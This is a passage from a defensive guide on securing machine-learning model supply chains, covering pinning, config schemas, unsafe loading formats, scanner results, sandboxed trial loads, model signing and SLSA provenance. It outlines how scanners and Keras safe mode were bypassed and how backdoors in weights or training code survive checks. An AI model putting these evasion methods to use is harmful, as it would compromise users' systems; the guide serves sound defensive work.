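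The developer can also pin the rest of her setup. Python's package installer, pip, can reject any package whose hash is not on her list, including packages that other packages depend on. She can pin the training script to a commit and the container image to its hash. If the public data is only a list of web addresses, she has to download the files once and hash her own copy. A pinned model's configuration file can also refer to code in a second repository, which needs its own pin.

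Finding every name that needs a pin takes some work. Unit 42 found model names in default arguments, documentation and example notebooks. Nguyen and colleagues describe projects in which a helper function downloads the model and passes only a file path to the loading function, so a reviewer who reads the loading line doesn't see the model's name.

Pinning a library to one version also blocks security fixes, and people already update slowly. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined downloads of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, after a release with important security patches. Versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones. A team that pins its libraries therefore needs to update the pins on a regular schedule and review what changed each time.

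### A schema for the settings

A schema is a list of the entries that a configuration file may contain, with a rule for each. The program refuses to start if an entry breaks its rule or doesn't appear in the schema. For the insurer's file, the rules might look like this:

| Entry | Rule | An edit it stops | An edit it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| `learning_rate` | Between 0.000001 and 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |
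| `max_tokens` | Between 384 and 512 | 64 | 400 |
| `seed` | Exactly 17 | Any other seed | None |
| `data` | One path, with a recorded hash | A different dataset | None |
| `label_map` | Four kinds of letter, two classes | A fifth kind of letter | "legal deadline" marked as routine |
| `base_model` | One name, with a commit | `examp1e-lab` | None |
| `_target_` | One of two named optimisers | Any other function | A switch to the other optimiser |

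The general rule in the table would accept a label map that marks legal deadlines as routine, even though this would do more damage than most changes to the learning rate. Where only one value is right, the schema should specify that value. This effectively pins the entry, so somebody has to update the schema after every legitimate change to it.

Lists of permitted classes are harder to get right, as the developers of Keras found. A Keras model file describes the model's layers in JSON, a plain text format, and Keras's "safe mode" is meant to stop such a file from running code. Digregorio and colleagues discovered that the description could name a Python function for starting other programs, and Keras would treat it as a layer and call it. To prevent this, Keras 3.9 permitted only a few trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then wrote a model file that named Keras's own internal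 functions, including one that switches safe mode off. A later fix requires each object to be a kind that Keras can save, and blocks several of those internal functions by name. A permitted list should therefore name individual classes rather than whole packages, which usually contain something an attacker can use.

The researchers found a different mistake in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. Skops checked one name and then called something else. In one case, it checked the combined module and class name from the file, but ignored the module name when it loaded the model and looked in another module. An attacker could pass the check by putting a harmless-looking module name in the file. NeMo's fix avoids this problem by looking up the name first and then checking what it found.

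### Formats that can run code

A pickle file is a program run by a simple interpreter built into Python. One instruction looks up a function by its module and name and puts it on a stack (a pile of values added and removed at the top). Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, and another calls the function and leaves the result there. To restore a table of weights, a legitimate file looks up a PyTorch function that rebuilds tables, supplies the shape and the numbers, and calls it. A malicious file does the same with a function that runs system commands. Blocking all function calls would stop most legitimate model files from loading.

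A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, data type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling functions.

Other formats fall in between. The table draws mostly on the comparison by Digregorio and colleagues.

| Format or setting | What it restores | Can it run code while loading? | What the user still has to trust |
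|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights | No | The model's code and settings |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | Weights | Not by design, since the reader accepts only tables of numbers and simple values | The model's code |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | Usually the whole model | Yes | Everything in the file |
| Keras, safe mode on | The whole model | Not by design, but three flaws allowed it | Keras's own checks |
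| Skops | The whole model | Not by design, but three flaws allowed it | The user's review of unfamiliar types |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The whole model | Yes | Everything in the file |
| ONNX | The operations and weights | Unlikely, since it has a limited set of operations | Little, but it suits finished models better than training |

The insurer's developer doesn't need a stranger's code to use a weights-only file, because her model has a standard design and the code for it is in the version of Transformers she has already pinned.

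Refusing pickle isn't always possible. PyTorch made `weights_only=True` the default in version 2.6.0, but Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that NeMo sets it back to false because NeMo would otherwise stop working. When the researchers reported another route through NeMo to NVIDIA, which develops it, the company agreed that the problem was real but put off a decision for a year because a fix would have made the program unusable.

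The names of these settings can also make people too confident. Digregorio and colleagues showed two nearly identical Keras scripts to 53 people who had experience sharing models. With safe mode off, 44 worried that the model might run code, but only 8 did with it on. But Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection, because "models are code".

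### What scanners miss

If the developer has to use a pickle file, she can scan it first. A scanner reads the file without loading it and looks for dangerous functions. Most scanners use a blocklist of functions, which has the same weakness as Hydra's blocklist.

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. They put an obvious attack into pickle files and packaged the files in 22 ways that common libraries can load, using various kinds of compression and nested archives. All four scanners missed the attack in 19 of the 22. They also found nine ways to make a file that causes an error in a scanner but still loads normally, and seven of these got past every scanner. They then collected 133 lesser-known functions that an attacker could use in place of the forbidden ones. The best scanner missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

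The company behind the best scanner has since updated it, so these figures describe the tools of early 2025. Later versions still miss some attacks. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on 15 of the substitute functions and ten of the packaging and error tricks. Fickling recognised all 15 functions but only three of the tricks. ModelAudit caught the most tricks, with five.

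The labels that Hugging Face shows its users can hide such gaps. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks with the site's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. Two of the three Skops attacks received the label "Safe" because none of the site's scanners could read the Skops format. One scanner classified the files as "not a model", and another reported "No issue". A harmless Keras model with a custom function got the label "Unsafe". The built-in pickle scanner also relied on file names, so it recognised a malicious pickle file when the name ended in .pkl or .pt but classified the same file as "not a pickle" when the name ended in .skops or .keras. A team that wants to refuse pickle should therefore check a file's contents and ignore its name.

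Ali and Case also compared several tools on a published collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | What it relies on | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Mostly forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and patterns of known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Analysis of the pickle instructions | 2 | 252 |
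| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| DynaHug | Differences from normal loading behaviour | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield (by Ali and Case) | Harmful actions while the model loads and runs | 47 | 0 |

Fickling's result is so poor because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives, and DynaHug flagged every file because its training examples all came from one kind of model. PickleBall analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. This stopped every malicious file but also a fifth of the harmless ones. That would be a serious problem for a site with two million models, but a team that uses five might have to sort out only one false alarm, which seems acceptable.

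When malicious files are rare, scanner flags are usually false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 models from public sites, the static scanners together flagged 565, and Ali and Case confirmed only eight as malicious. A flagged model is therefore probably harmless, but the developer's simplest response is still to look for a safetensors version.

### Loading the model on an isolated machine

A dangerous function hidden from a scanner still does the same thing when it runs, so the developer can load the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what happens. The sandbox should have no network connection, no passwords and none of the insurer's letters. Before loading the file, she downloads it and checks its hash on a different machine.

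Suspicious activity is hard to identify. Loading a model can produce thousands of system calls (requests from a program to the operating system to open a file, start a process or make a connection), and most come from the libraries. Ali and Case cite an earlier tool that watched for suspicious calls, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms.

ModelShield tries to trace each system call back to the model. It first identifies the file's format and generates a suitable input, such as a random image or a row of tokens. It wraps the functions that load and run models, so that each use of a model gets an identifier. A small monitoring program inside the Linux kernel attaches this identifier to each system call and passes it on to any new threads or processes. ModelShield then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. Opening a private key raises an alarm only if the model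 also does something with it, for instance sends out roughly as many bytes as it read, allowing for the length that encoding adds.

ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 files. Of the 37 it missed, one contained no attack, four contained attacks that failed to work, and four targeted Windows. Another five needed packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers had installed them. The other 23 ran code without doing anything that ModelShield classifies as harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. ModelShield therefore caught all 52 files that could do real damage on Linux, including the five that needed packages, although Ali and Case themselves decided what counted as damage. The developer should also reject a file that only prints "you are hacked", because its author could later replace the message with harmful code.

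None of the 252 files caused a false alarm, which is encouraging, but with a sample of that size the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded in the spring of 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those. ModelAudit, the best of the static scanners, recognised 38 of the 41, and PickleScan recognised 23. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield had already found. In the sample of 10,000, where the candidates came from the static scanners, ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Two of the three it missed crashed before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it.

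The researchers class only two of the 41 as real malware. One was uploaded as a version of the Qwen2 language model and opened a connection that let somebody control the victim's computer. It used a packaging trick from Liu and colleagues' paper. After three days on the site it had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. The other was uploaded as a small set of fine-tuning weights. It collected the computer's user list and environment variables and sent them to outside servers. Programs often keep passwords in environment variables, which is a good reason to leave those variables out of the sandbox. By 19 August, the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two they class as real malware.

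A much simpler check, comparing the size of the weights file with its expected size, would have exposed the fake Qwen2 model. The file was 10.2 kilobytes but should have been about 300 megabytes. The expected size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight, which takes a few seconds to calculate and needs no special software.

A trial load should also run the model, because 19 of the 41 malicious models acted only when something used the loaded object. The other 22 acted while loading. Code that waits for a certain date or input can still escape detection. The lack of a network also makes some attacks harder to recognise, because a program that can't connect never sends the stolen data. But all the developer's files are already on the machine, so once she has set her libraries to work offline, she can reject any model that tries to connect. This rule is stricter than a public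 site could use.

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which is negligible compared with a training run. But neither a scanner nor a sandbox can detect a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model makes the same system calls as a clean one.

### A short training job with known results

The developer also needs to check what her setup teaches the model. She can keep a small reference job, say 320 letters in batches of 32, with a fixed seed and 200 training steps. She runs it several times with a version of the setup that she trusts, and records the loss at each step, the finished model's answers to 50 fixed letters, and the time per step. Before each real run, she repeats the job and compares the results with those from the trusted runs. She can set the tolerance based on how much the trusted runs differ from one another.

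The published attacks give some idea of how much this would catch. The blind attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov adds a second loss, which in the earlier example raised the returned value from 0.21 to 0.44 and slowed every step. The reference job should reveal both the higher value and the slower steps, unless the attacker delays the change. The data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues does nothing during the first pass through the data. The reference job would still reach the harmful part, because a pass through 320 letters takes only ten steps. A 200-step trial on the full collection might end before the attack began.

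Other attacks, such as a backdoor already in the starting weights, would leave the results unchanged. The runtime extension that Rahaman and colleagues built is triggered by a specially marked image, and a reference job contains none. Malicious code could also detect the reference job by its size and stay inactive until the real one. The developer can make this harder by comparing the first few hundred steps of the real job under the old and new versions of her setup. Comparing computation graphs would check the loss calculation more directly but takes much more work.

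The first recording also has to come from an uncompromised setup. If the script was already malicious when the developer made the recording, the loss curve she saved as her standard came from the attacker's code.

### One changed number

Suppose the insurer's configuration file matches last month's except that the learning rate has dropped from 0.00002 to 0.000005. An attacker might make this change to help a backdoor in the starting weights survive fine-tuning.

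In a simplified calculation of the effect's size, the loss starts at 0.69, the value for guessing between two classes, and can fall to 0.15 at best. Each step closes 1% of the remaining gap at the old rate and 0.25% at the new one. Training on the developer's own letters also weakens the backdoor, but much more slowly, by 0.02% per step at the old rate and 0.005% at the new one.

| | Old rate | New rate |
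|---|---|---|
| Loss after 200 steps | 0.15 + 0.54 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22 | 0.15 + 0.54 × 0.9975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.48 |
| Loss after 3,000 steps | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Backdoor left after 3,000 steps | 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55% | 0.99995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86% |

After a full run of 3,000 steps, the two models have the same loss, so a test of the finished model would probably show no difference. The short reference job shows a large one. Here is how each check would respond:

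| Check | Does it notice the change? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the configuration file | Yes, as it would notice a corrected spelling in a comment |
| Schema | No, because 0.000005 is within the permitted range |
| List of permitted classes | No, because the optimiser is the same |
| Scanner and trial load | No, because the change adds no code |
| Reference job | Yes, because the loss after 200 steps is 0.48 and not 0.22 |
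| Accuracy of the finished model | Probably not |

An attacker could make a smaller change to stay within the reference job's tolerance. If the trusted runs ended with losses between 0.21 and 0.24, a learning rate of 0.000018 would give a loss of 0.24 and pass. But it would leave 58% of the backdoor in place, compared with 55% at the old rate, so the attacker would gain almost nothing.

The hash and the reference job can show that something changed, but not whether the change is harmful. To stop the model from forgetting too much of its original training, a colleague might lower the learning rate to the same value an attacker would choose. The file's hash and the job's curve would be the same in both cases. The edit is dangerous only if somebody has tampered with the starting weights, and the configuration file doesn't show whether they have.

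The team has to ask who changed the configuration file and why. If the reason is good, they record a new hash and reference curve. The person who edits the file should not be able to update those records alone, because an attacker with that person's account could then change both the learning rate and the records used to detect the change.

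## What does a signature on a model prove?

The developer's records from earlier runs can't help her check a model she is downloading for the first time, and a hash from the download page is no more trustworthy than the page. She can instead check the publisher's signature, which an attacker who controls only the download page can't forge.

In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced a free model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues then turned the tool's file format into a standard that other software can follow, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

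### From a folder of files to a signed bundle

The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number whose matching public key lets anybody check the signature. It packs the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into one file called a bundle. The bundle is usually named `model.sig` and sits beside the model, whose own files don't change.

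To verify the model, the user's copy of the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the new hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that one signature should cover all the files because, if each file had its own, somebody could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer and every signature would still be valid.

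By default, the manifest covers everything in the folder except Git's own files, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). That includes the configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template and any Python code that comes with the model. It doesn't cover the libraries, the container image, a training script kept elsewhere, or code that the configuration file points to in a second repository.

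Signers can leave files out of the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the tool can skip the same files during verification. Users can also tell the tool to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. This is convenient when a folder contains the user's own notes, but it also lets an attacker add files without causing verification to fail. A program that looks for an optional file by name, such as a separate chat template, might then load one that nobody signed.

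The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* used templates to exploit partial signing. It would have failed if the publisher had signed the whole release and the user had checked all of it before running the model. The project is still deciding which files to leave out of signatures by default. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving out signature and attestation files so that people could add new attestations without invalidating the original signature. In April 2026 the proposal was on hold while the project worked on a more general rule.

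### One changed digit

Suppose example-lab's model has three files, and an attacker changes one of them on the download page. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `4b90e1c7` | `d2361fa8` |
| `model.safetensors` | `a17c53e0` | `a17c53e0` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `0e8d64b9` | `0e8d64b9` |

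If an attacker changes a length limit in `config.json` from 512 tokens to 112, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. Verification also failed when Red Hat deleted the configuration file from one of IBM's Granite models.

The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the old signature would no longer match. The attacker would do better to create a new manifest and sign it with their own account. That signature would be valid, and the only thing wrong with it would be the signer's name.

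| What the attacker does | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Do the hashes match? | Is it the expected signer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the configuration file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changes the manifest as well | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signs the changed set with another account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs the changed set with example-lab's stolen account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row is why the tool won't check a Sigstore signature until the user states which identity she expects and which login service should have confirmed it. But if she copies that identity from the download page, she may copy the attacker's. IBM gives the signing address for its Granite models on its own website, while the models are on Hugging Face, so an attacker would have to alter both.

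When a check failed in version 1.0 of the tool, the command-line program also reported that verification had passed and returned the exit code for success, according to Sigstore's release notes. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted the altered configuration file. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault, but a team would be wise to test its own pipeline with a deliberately damaged model.

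### Keys that last ten minutes

Publishers traditionally sign with a key that they keep for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign files in the publisher's name until users learn to reject it. Sigstore avoids this with what it calls keyless signing, which uses a key that exists for only a few minutes.

When example-lab's engineer signs a model, she logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which gives her a token confirming who she is. The tool creates a new pair of keys on her computer. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, with proof that she holds the private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to her identity and is typically valid for ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which she never needs again. An automated job can sign a model the same way, with an identity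 that names the job and its repository.

The tool also sends the signature and the certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, which is a public, append-only list of signing events. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the tool adds this proof to the bundle. Users can later check the entry's timestamp to confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

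The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, and H(x‖y) is the hash of x and y joined together. The log computes a = H(h₁‖h₂), b = H(h₃‖h₄) and the root r = H(a‖b). To prove that the third entry is present, it supplies only h₄ and a. The user computes H(a‖H(h₃‖h₄)) and checks that the result equals r. With a billion entries, the proof would need only about 30 hashes.

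| | Long-lived key | Sigstore's keyless signing |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | The private key | Access to the signer's login |
| What the user must know | The right public key | The right identity and login service |
| Whom the user must trust besides the signer | Nobody, or the authority that certified the key | The login service, Fulcio and Rekor |
| Public trace of a false signature | None | An entry in the log |

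CoSAI prefers short-lived certificates because long-lived keys can leak. It gives the SolarWinds hack as an example, but short-lived certificates would have made no difference there, because the attackers put their code into the company's software before the company signed it.

The log helps only if somebody checks it. If a thief signs a model with example-lab's account, the signature appears in the log, and Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity. But Sigstore's own monitoring program was still under development in October 2025. And if example-lab searches the log only for its own name, it won't find signatures made under a look-alike name.

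Google (2025) seems to overstate the log's protection in claiming that it makes it impossible to give different users different versions of a model. A dishonest publisher could sign two versions, enter both in the log and send one to a single victim, whose check would succeed. The log would hold evidence of the other version, but the victim's tool checks only that a signature is in the log and doesn't look for others.

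### Valid signatures on bad models

Suppose the insurer's developer trained her letter-sorter with the altered loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe. She doesn't know about the backdoor and signs the finished model. Her valid signature shows that she approved these files, but not that the training and code were free of tampering. It also gives no reason to trust her, since a criminal can open a GitHub account and sign models with it.

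A signature can also reveal only changes made after signing. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. It recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads the files into memory. Otherwise, someone could change the files after the check.

CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminated" the risk that a malicious hosting site could alter a model. This is true if every user checks every file against the right identity. The site could still send users an old version that has a known flaw and a valid signature from the right publisher. Pinning the model to a commit would prevent that.

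Many people also never run the files that the publisher signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that users often run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes this copy and can sign it, but no signature connects it to the original, and someone who planted a backdoor during the conversion could sign the result just as validly.

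A user could check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if she knew exactly how it was done. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the environment in which the conversion program was built, such as the compiler and its settings for decimal arithmetic. GGUF has no field for this information, and a user can try likely settings until the hashes match, so the result is less damning than it looks.

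The researchers then tried the conversion for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. They couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format using only the information on the model pages. The pages left out one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each group of weights. With those details, seven of eight quantized files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Even an exact match doesn't show whether the original weights were backdoored, because an honest conversion of a backdoored model also gives the same file every time.

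### The argument for signing models anyway

Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that signatures won't keep bad models off model hubs. Attackers register names that resemble famous ones, and researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let strangers upload models to other people's accounts. Security engineers have tried for decades to prevent such attacks, but Meiklejohn and colleagues think it is more realistic to make misuse detectable than to prevent it.

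Meiklejohn and colleagues want public logs for models like those of Certificate Transparency, which followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identities of websites. Those logs record the certificates that such companies issue, so a website's owner can discover one she didn't request. The researchers chose Sigstore partly because the other systems they considered either made users look after their own keys or weren't ready for production.

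They also want hubs to handle most of the signing. A publisher has to log in before uploading a model, so the hub could confirm her identity to Sigstore and sign the model by default. This would probably increase adoption more than advice would, but it weakens the protection. A thief with a leaked token might get a valid signature along with the upload, and a dishonest hub could falsely confirm anyone's identity. The publisher would then have to find the false entry in the log.

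The paper considers the objections that the tools and the field are changing too fast for a standard, and that signing adds too much overhead. It responds to the first by arguing that hubs can adopt signing before every training library does, and to the second with measurements from a machine with 128 virtual processors.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
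| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 0.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |

Hashing takes nearly all of the time. To speed it up, the tool can cut a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel and compute H(H(C₁)‖…‖H(Cₙ)). Disk speed then becomes the limit. The times for the two smaller models are so low because the machine could keep their files in memory. At the speed implied by the largest model, about 1.2 GB per second, the 30 GB model would take around 26 seconds, which is still a small delay for a developer who has just downloaded 30 GB.

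Verification time matters more to a company that starts many copies of a large model, because each machine has to hash the files again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls verification a significant bottleneck when dozens of parties contribute to one model, and proposes moving the work to graphics processors. *Sentry* (2025) keeps Sigstore's signature structure and applies it to datasets as well as models. Neither proposal gives the insurer a reason to skip the check on its small letter-sorting model.

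Keyless signing also raises a privacy problem, because it puts the signer's identity, often an email address, in a permanent public log. A competitor could watch the log to see when a company signs models, even ones it never publishes. The tool lets a company avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore or signing with an ordinary key, but outsiders then have no public log to monitor.

Training data raises a separate privacy problem, because publishers rarely want to reveal it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a publisher compute one short fingerprint of the whole dataset, which could later be used to prove that a given document was or wasn't in it without revealing the others. Preparing the fingerprint took 96 seconds for 100 million entries, and each proof took a few tens of microseconds. However, the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model trained on that dataset, which would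 take further evidence about the training run.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. NVIDIA shows a badge on each signed model's page and explains how to verify the signature with the OpenSSF tool. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Google's security team worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on adding signatures there. These sources don't show how many Kaggle models are now signed.

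Hugging Face, which has far more models, lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older system based on long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues, relying partly on *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), put the share of models that use this below 2%. There seems to be no later count, and none at all for OMS signatures, so the share of public models with a signature in late 2026 is uncertain, though probably small.

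Whether publishers sign their packages seems to depend more on a site's rules than on the quality of its tools. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, requires signatures, so publishers sign. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, made signatures optional. Few publishers used them, users couldn't verify many of them, and PyPI eventually dropped the feature.

Signature checking lags behind signing. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's launch post for version 1.0, the developers imagined hubs that verify every upload and training libraries that sign a model each time it is saved. More than a year later, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual step. No major loading library appears to check signatures by default.

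Companies that run their models on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, are an exception. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that verifies a model's signature before the container that uses the model starts. Red Hat ships the add-on in one of its products. It acts only on containers that an administrator has labelled for checking, so if the administrator forgets the label, the model's signature isn't checked.

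Making the check harder to forget may matter as much as the cryptography. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that people who find signing tools difficult may set them up wrongly or skip verification. The OpenSSF tool requires the user to type an exact identity and the address of a login service, which is good for security, but a hurried developer could get either one wrong.

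The insurer can benefit from signatures even if example-lab never signs anything. Once the developer has scanned and tested a model, she can sign the folder with the firm's own identity. The training machine and the letter server would then refuse any model without that signature. To swap the files between her tests and their use, an attacker would also have to get into the firm's signing account or change the program that checks signatures. The signature wouldn't tell her who made the model or whether it has a backdoor.

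## How can a provenance record tie a model to its code and configuration?

The insurer's developer can sign her letter-sorter, but the signature doesn't show which script, settings or starting weights produced it. A signed provenance record can supply this information. Software engineers have a format for such records, the OpenSSF specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). It builds on in-toto, a general format that identifies files by their hashes and attaches a claim about them. In a SLSA record, the claim is that a particular service made these files from particular inputs.

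In 2023, Google proposed using SLSA for models by treating a training run as a software build and the training data as one of its dependencies. It argued that SLSA needed no special extension for this, though it wanted better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. The fields correspond roughly as follows:

| SLSA field | Meaning | For the letter-sorter |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The output and its hash | The finished weights, tokenizer and configuration |
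| `builder.id` | The service that ran the job, which everyone has to trust | The firm's training service |
| `buildType` | The kind of job | Fine-tuning a text classifier |
| `externalParameters` | Settings from outside the service | The name of the configuration file and any settings typed on the command line |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the service chose | The number and type of processors |
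| `resolvedDependencies` | What the job fetched, with hashes | The script's commit, configuration file, container image, libraries, letters and starting weights |
| `metadata`, `byproducts` | Times, logs and similar | Start, finish and the loss at each step |

A model consists of several files, so CoSAI suggests combining their hashes into one root hash that a SLSA record can use to identify the whole model.

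SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, and whoever receives the provenance record has to check them. It therefore recommends moving settings into a file with its own hash, so that one hash comparison checks them all. Training code usually reads its settings from a file already.

A provenance record needs to include a hash of the training code as well as hashes of the configuration and the data. *Laminator* (2024), which uses secure hardware to certify facts about models, describes training as a function of a dataset, a model configuration file and a training configuration file. A record of only those three inputs would not reveal the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, which changes the training code.

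### A record and a policy for the letter-sorter

In plain words, with invented and shortened hashes, the record for one run might be:

- **Output:** a model folder with root hash `7be2`
- **Run by:** the insurer's training service, from 09:14 to 11:52 on 5 October
- **Job:** fine-tune a text classifier
- **Settings from outside:** use `letters.yaml`, with no other changes
- **Inputs:** training script at commit `51fa`, `letters.yaml` with hash `c80d`, container image `e19b`, library list `2d47`, letters `90ac`, starting model `a17c`
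- **Signed by:** the training service

The server that sorts the letters loads a model only if its record satisfies six rules:

1. The training service ran the job and signed the record.
2. The root hash matches the files on the server.
3. Two people have approved the script's commit.
4. The configuration file has an approved hash, and the record contains no other outside settings.
5. The container image and every library have approved hashes.
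6. The letters and the starting model have approved hashes.

In one run, a colleague uses a branch of the script with a new file, `smooth_loss.py`. The file contains the blind attack's second loss, which he copied from a stranger without understanding it. The finished model scores 94% on the test letters, but rule 3 rejects it because the record contains commit `b6e0`, which nobody has approved. If he had installed the same loss function as a package, rule 5 would have rejected the model. The rules would also reject a harmless loss function until two people had looked at it.

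In another run, somebody has lowered the learning rate in `letters.yaml` from 0.00002 to 0.000005. This changes the file's hash to `3f9e`, so rule 4 rejects the model. An attacker who knew the rule might leave the file alone and type the new learning rate on the command line. The file's hash would match, but rule 4 would still reject the model because the new value would appear among the outside settings. At its highest level, SLSA requires the list of outside settings to be complete.

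Even at that level, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at a complete list of inputs. If an approved script downloads a loss function while it runs, the record may omit the download, and the model will still pass all six rules. The insurer can prevent this by giving the job its inputs in advance and cutting off its network connection. These precautions don't help if both reviewers approve the script without noticing a backdoor in it.

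The starting model from example-lab may arrive with no record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate between outside files and a firm's systems that can allow, quarantine or block each file. In the paper's example, a downloaded model has no signature and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so someone can convert the file or ask the publisher for a record. If a trial load then shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model.

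Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design. They plan to measure the share of attack steps that at least one rule flags. This measure could make the gate look better than it is, because a rule may flag an attack for an unrelated reason, such as a missing signature, which is also common among harmless models.

### Who writes the record

The simplest way to produce a provenance record is for the training script to write one when it finishes, but a hostile library in the same process could alter it. The library could train the model with a malicious loss function and record the hash of a clean copy, and the developer would unknowingly sign the false record.

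SLSA's *Build* levels reflect this problem:

| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | A record exists, but it may be unsigned or incomplete | "Trivial" |
| 2 | A hosted service writes and signs the record | Requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service also isolates runs from each other and keeps its signing key away from the user's code | Requires a flaw that most attackers couldn't exploit |

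At level 3, the hostile library can still corrupt the model, but it can't reach the key needed to sign a false record. If the record includes the library's hash, the insurer can later search its records for every model trained with that library and retrain only those.

GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and GitLab CI already produced SLSA records for ordinary software, and Google recommended them for models that don't need GPUs or Google's own AI chips. A very small model that sorts letters might qualify, but most language models would not.

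Even level 3 assumes that the service itself is honest and secure. An administrator who controls it could have it sign anything.

### Why a training run is harder to record than a software build

Software builds often take minutes, but training a large model can take weeks, with restarts after hardware failures. Each restart loads a checkpoint from storage. Someone with access to that storage could replace the checkpoint while training is stopped, and a provenance record that covers only the original inputs and the final output would not reveal the change.

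The service can avoid this gap by treating each stretch of training as a separate build. The first build's record gives the hash of the checkpoint it produced, and the second build's record lists the same hash as an input. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's internal values and the position in the data, because both affect the rest of training. Large runs also spread the work over many machines. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft on securing the computers that run builds, has only "TODO" under its heading for distributed builds.

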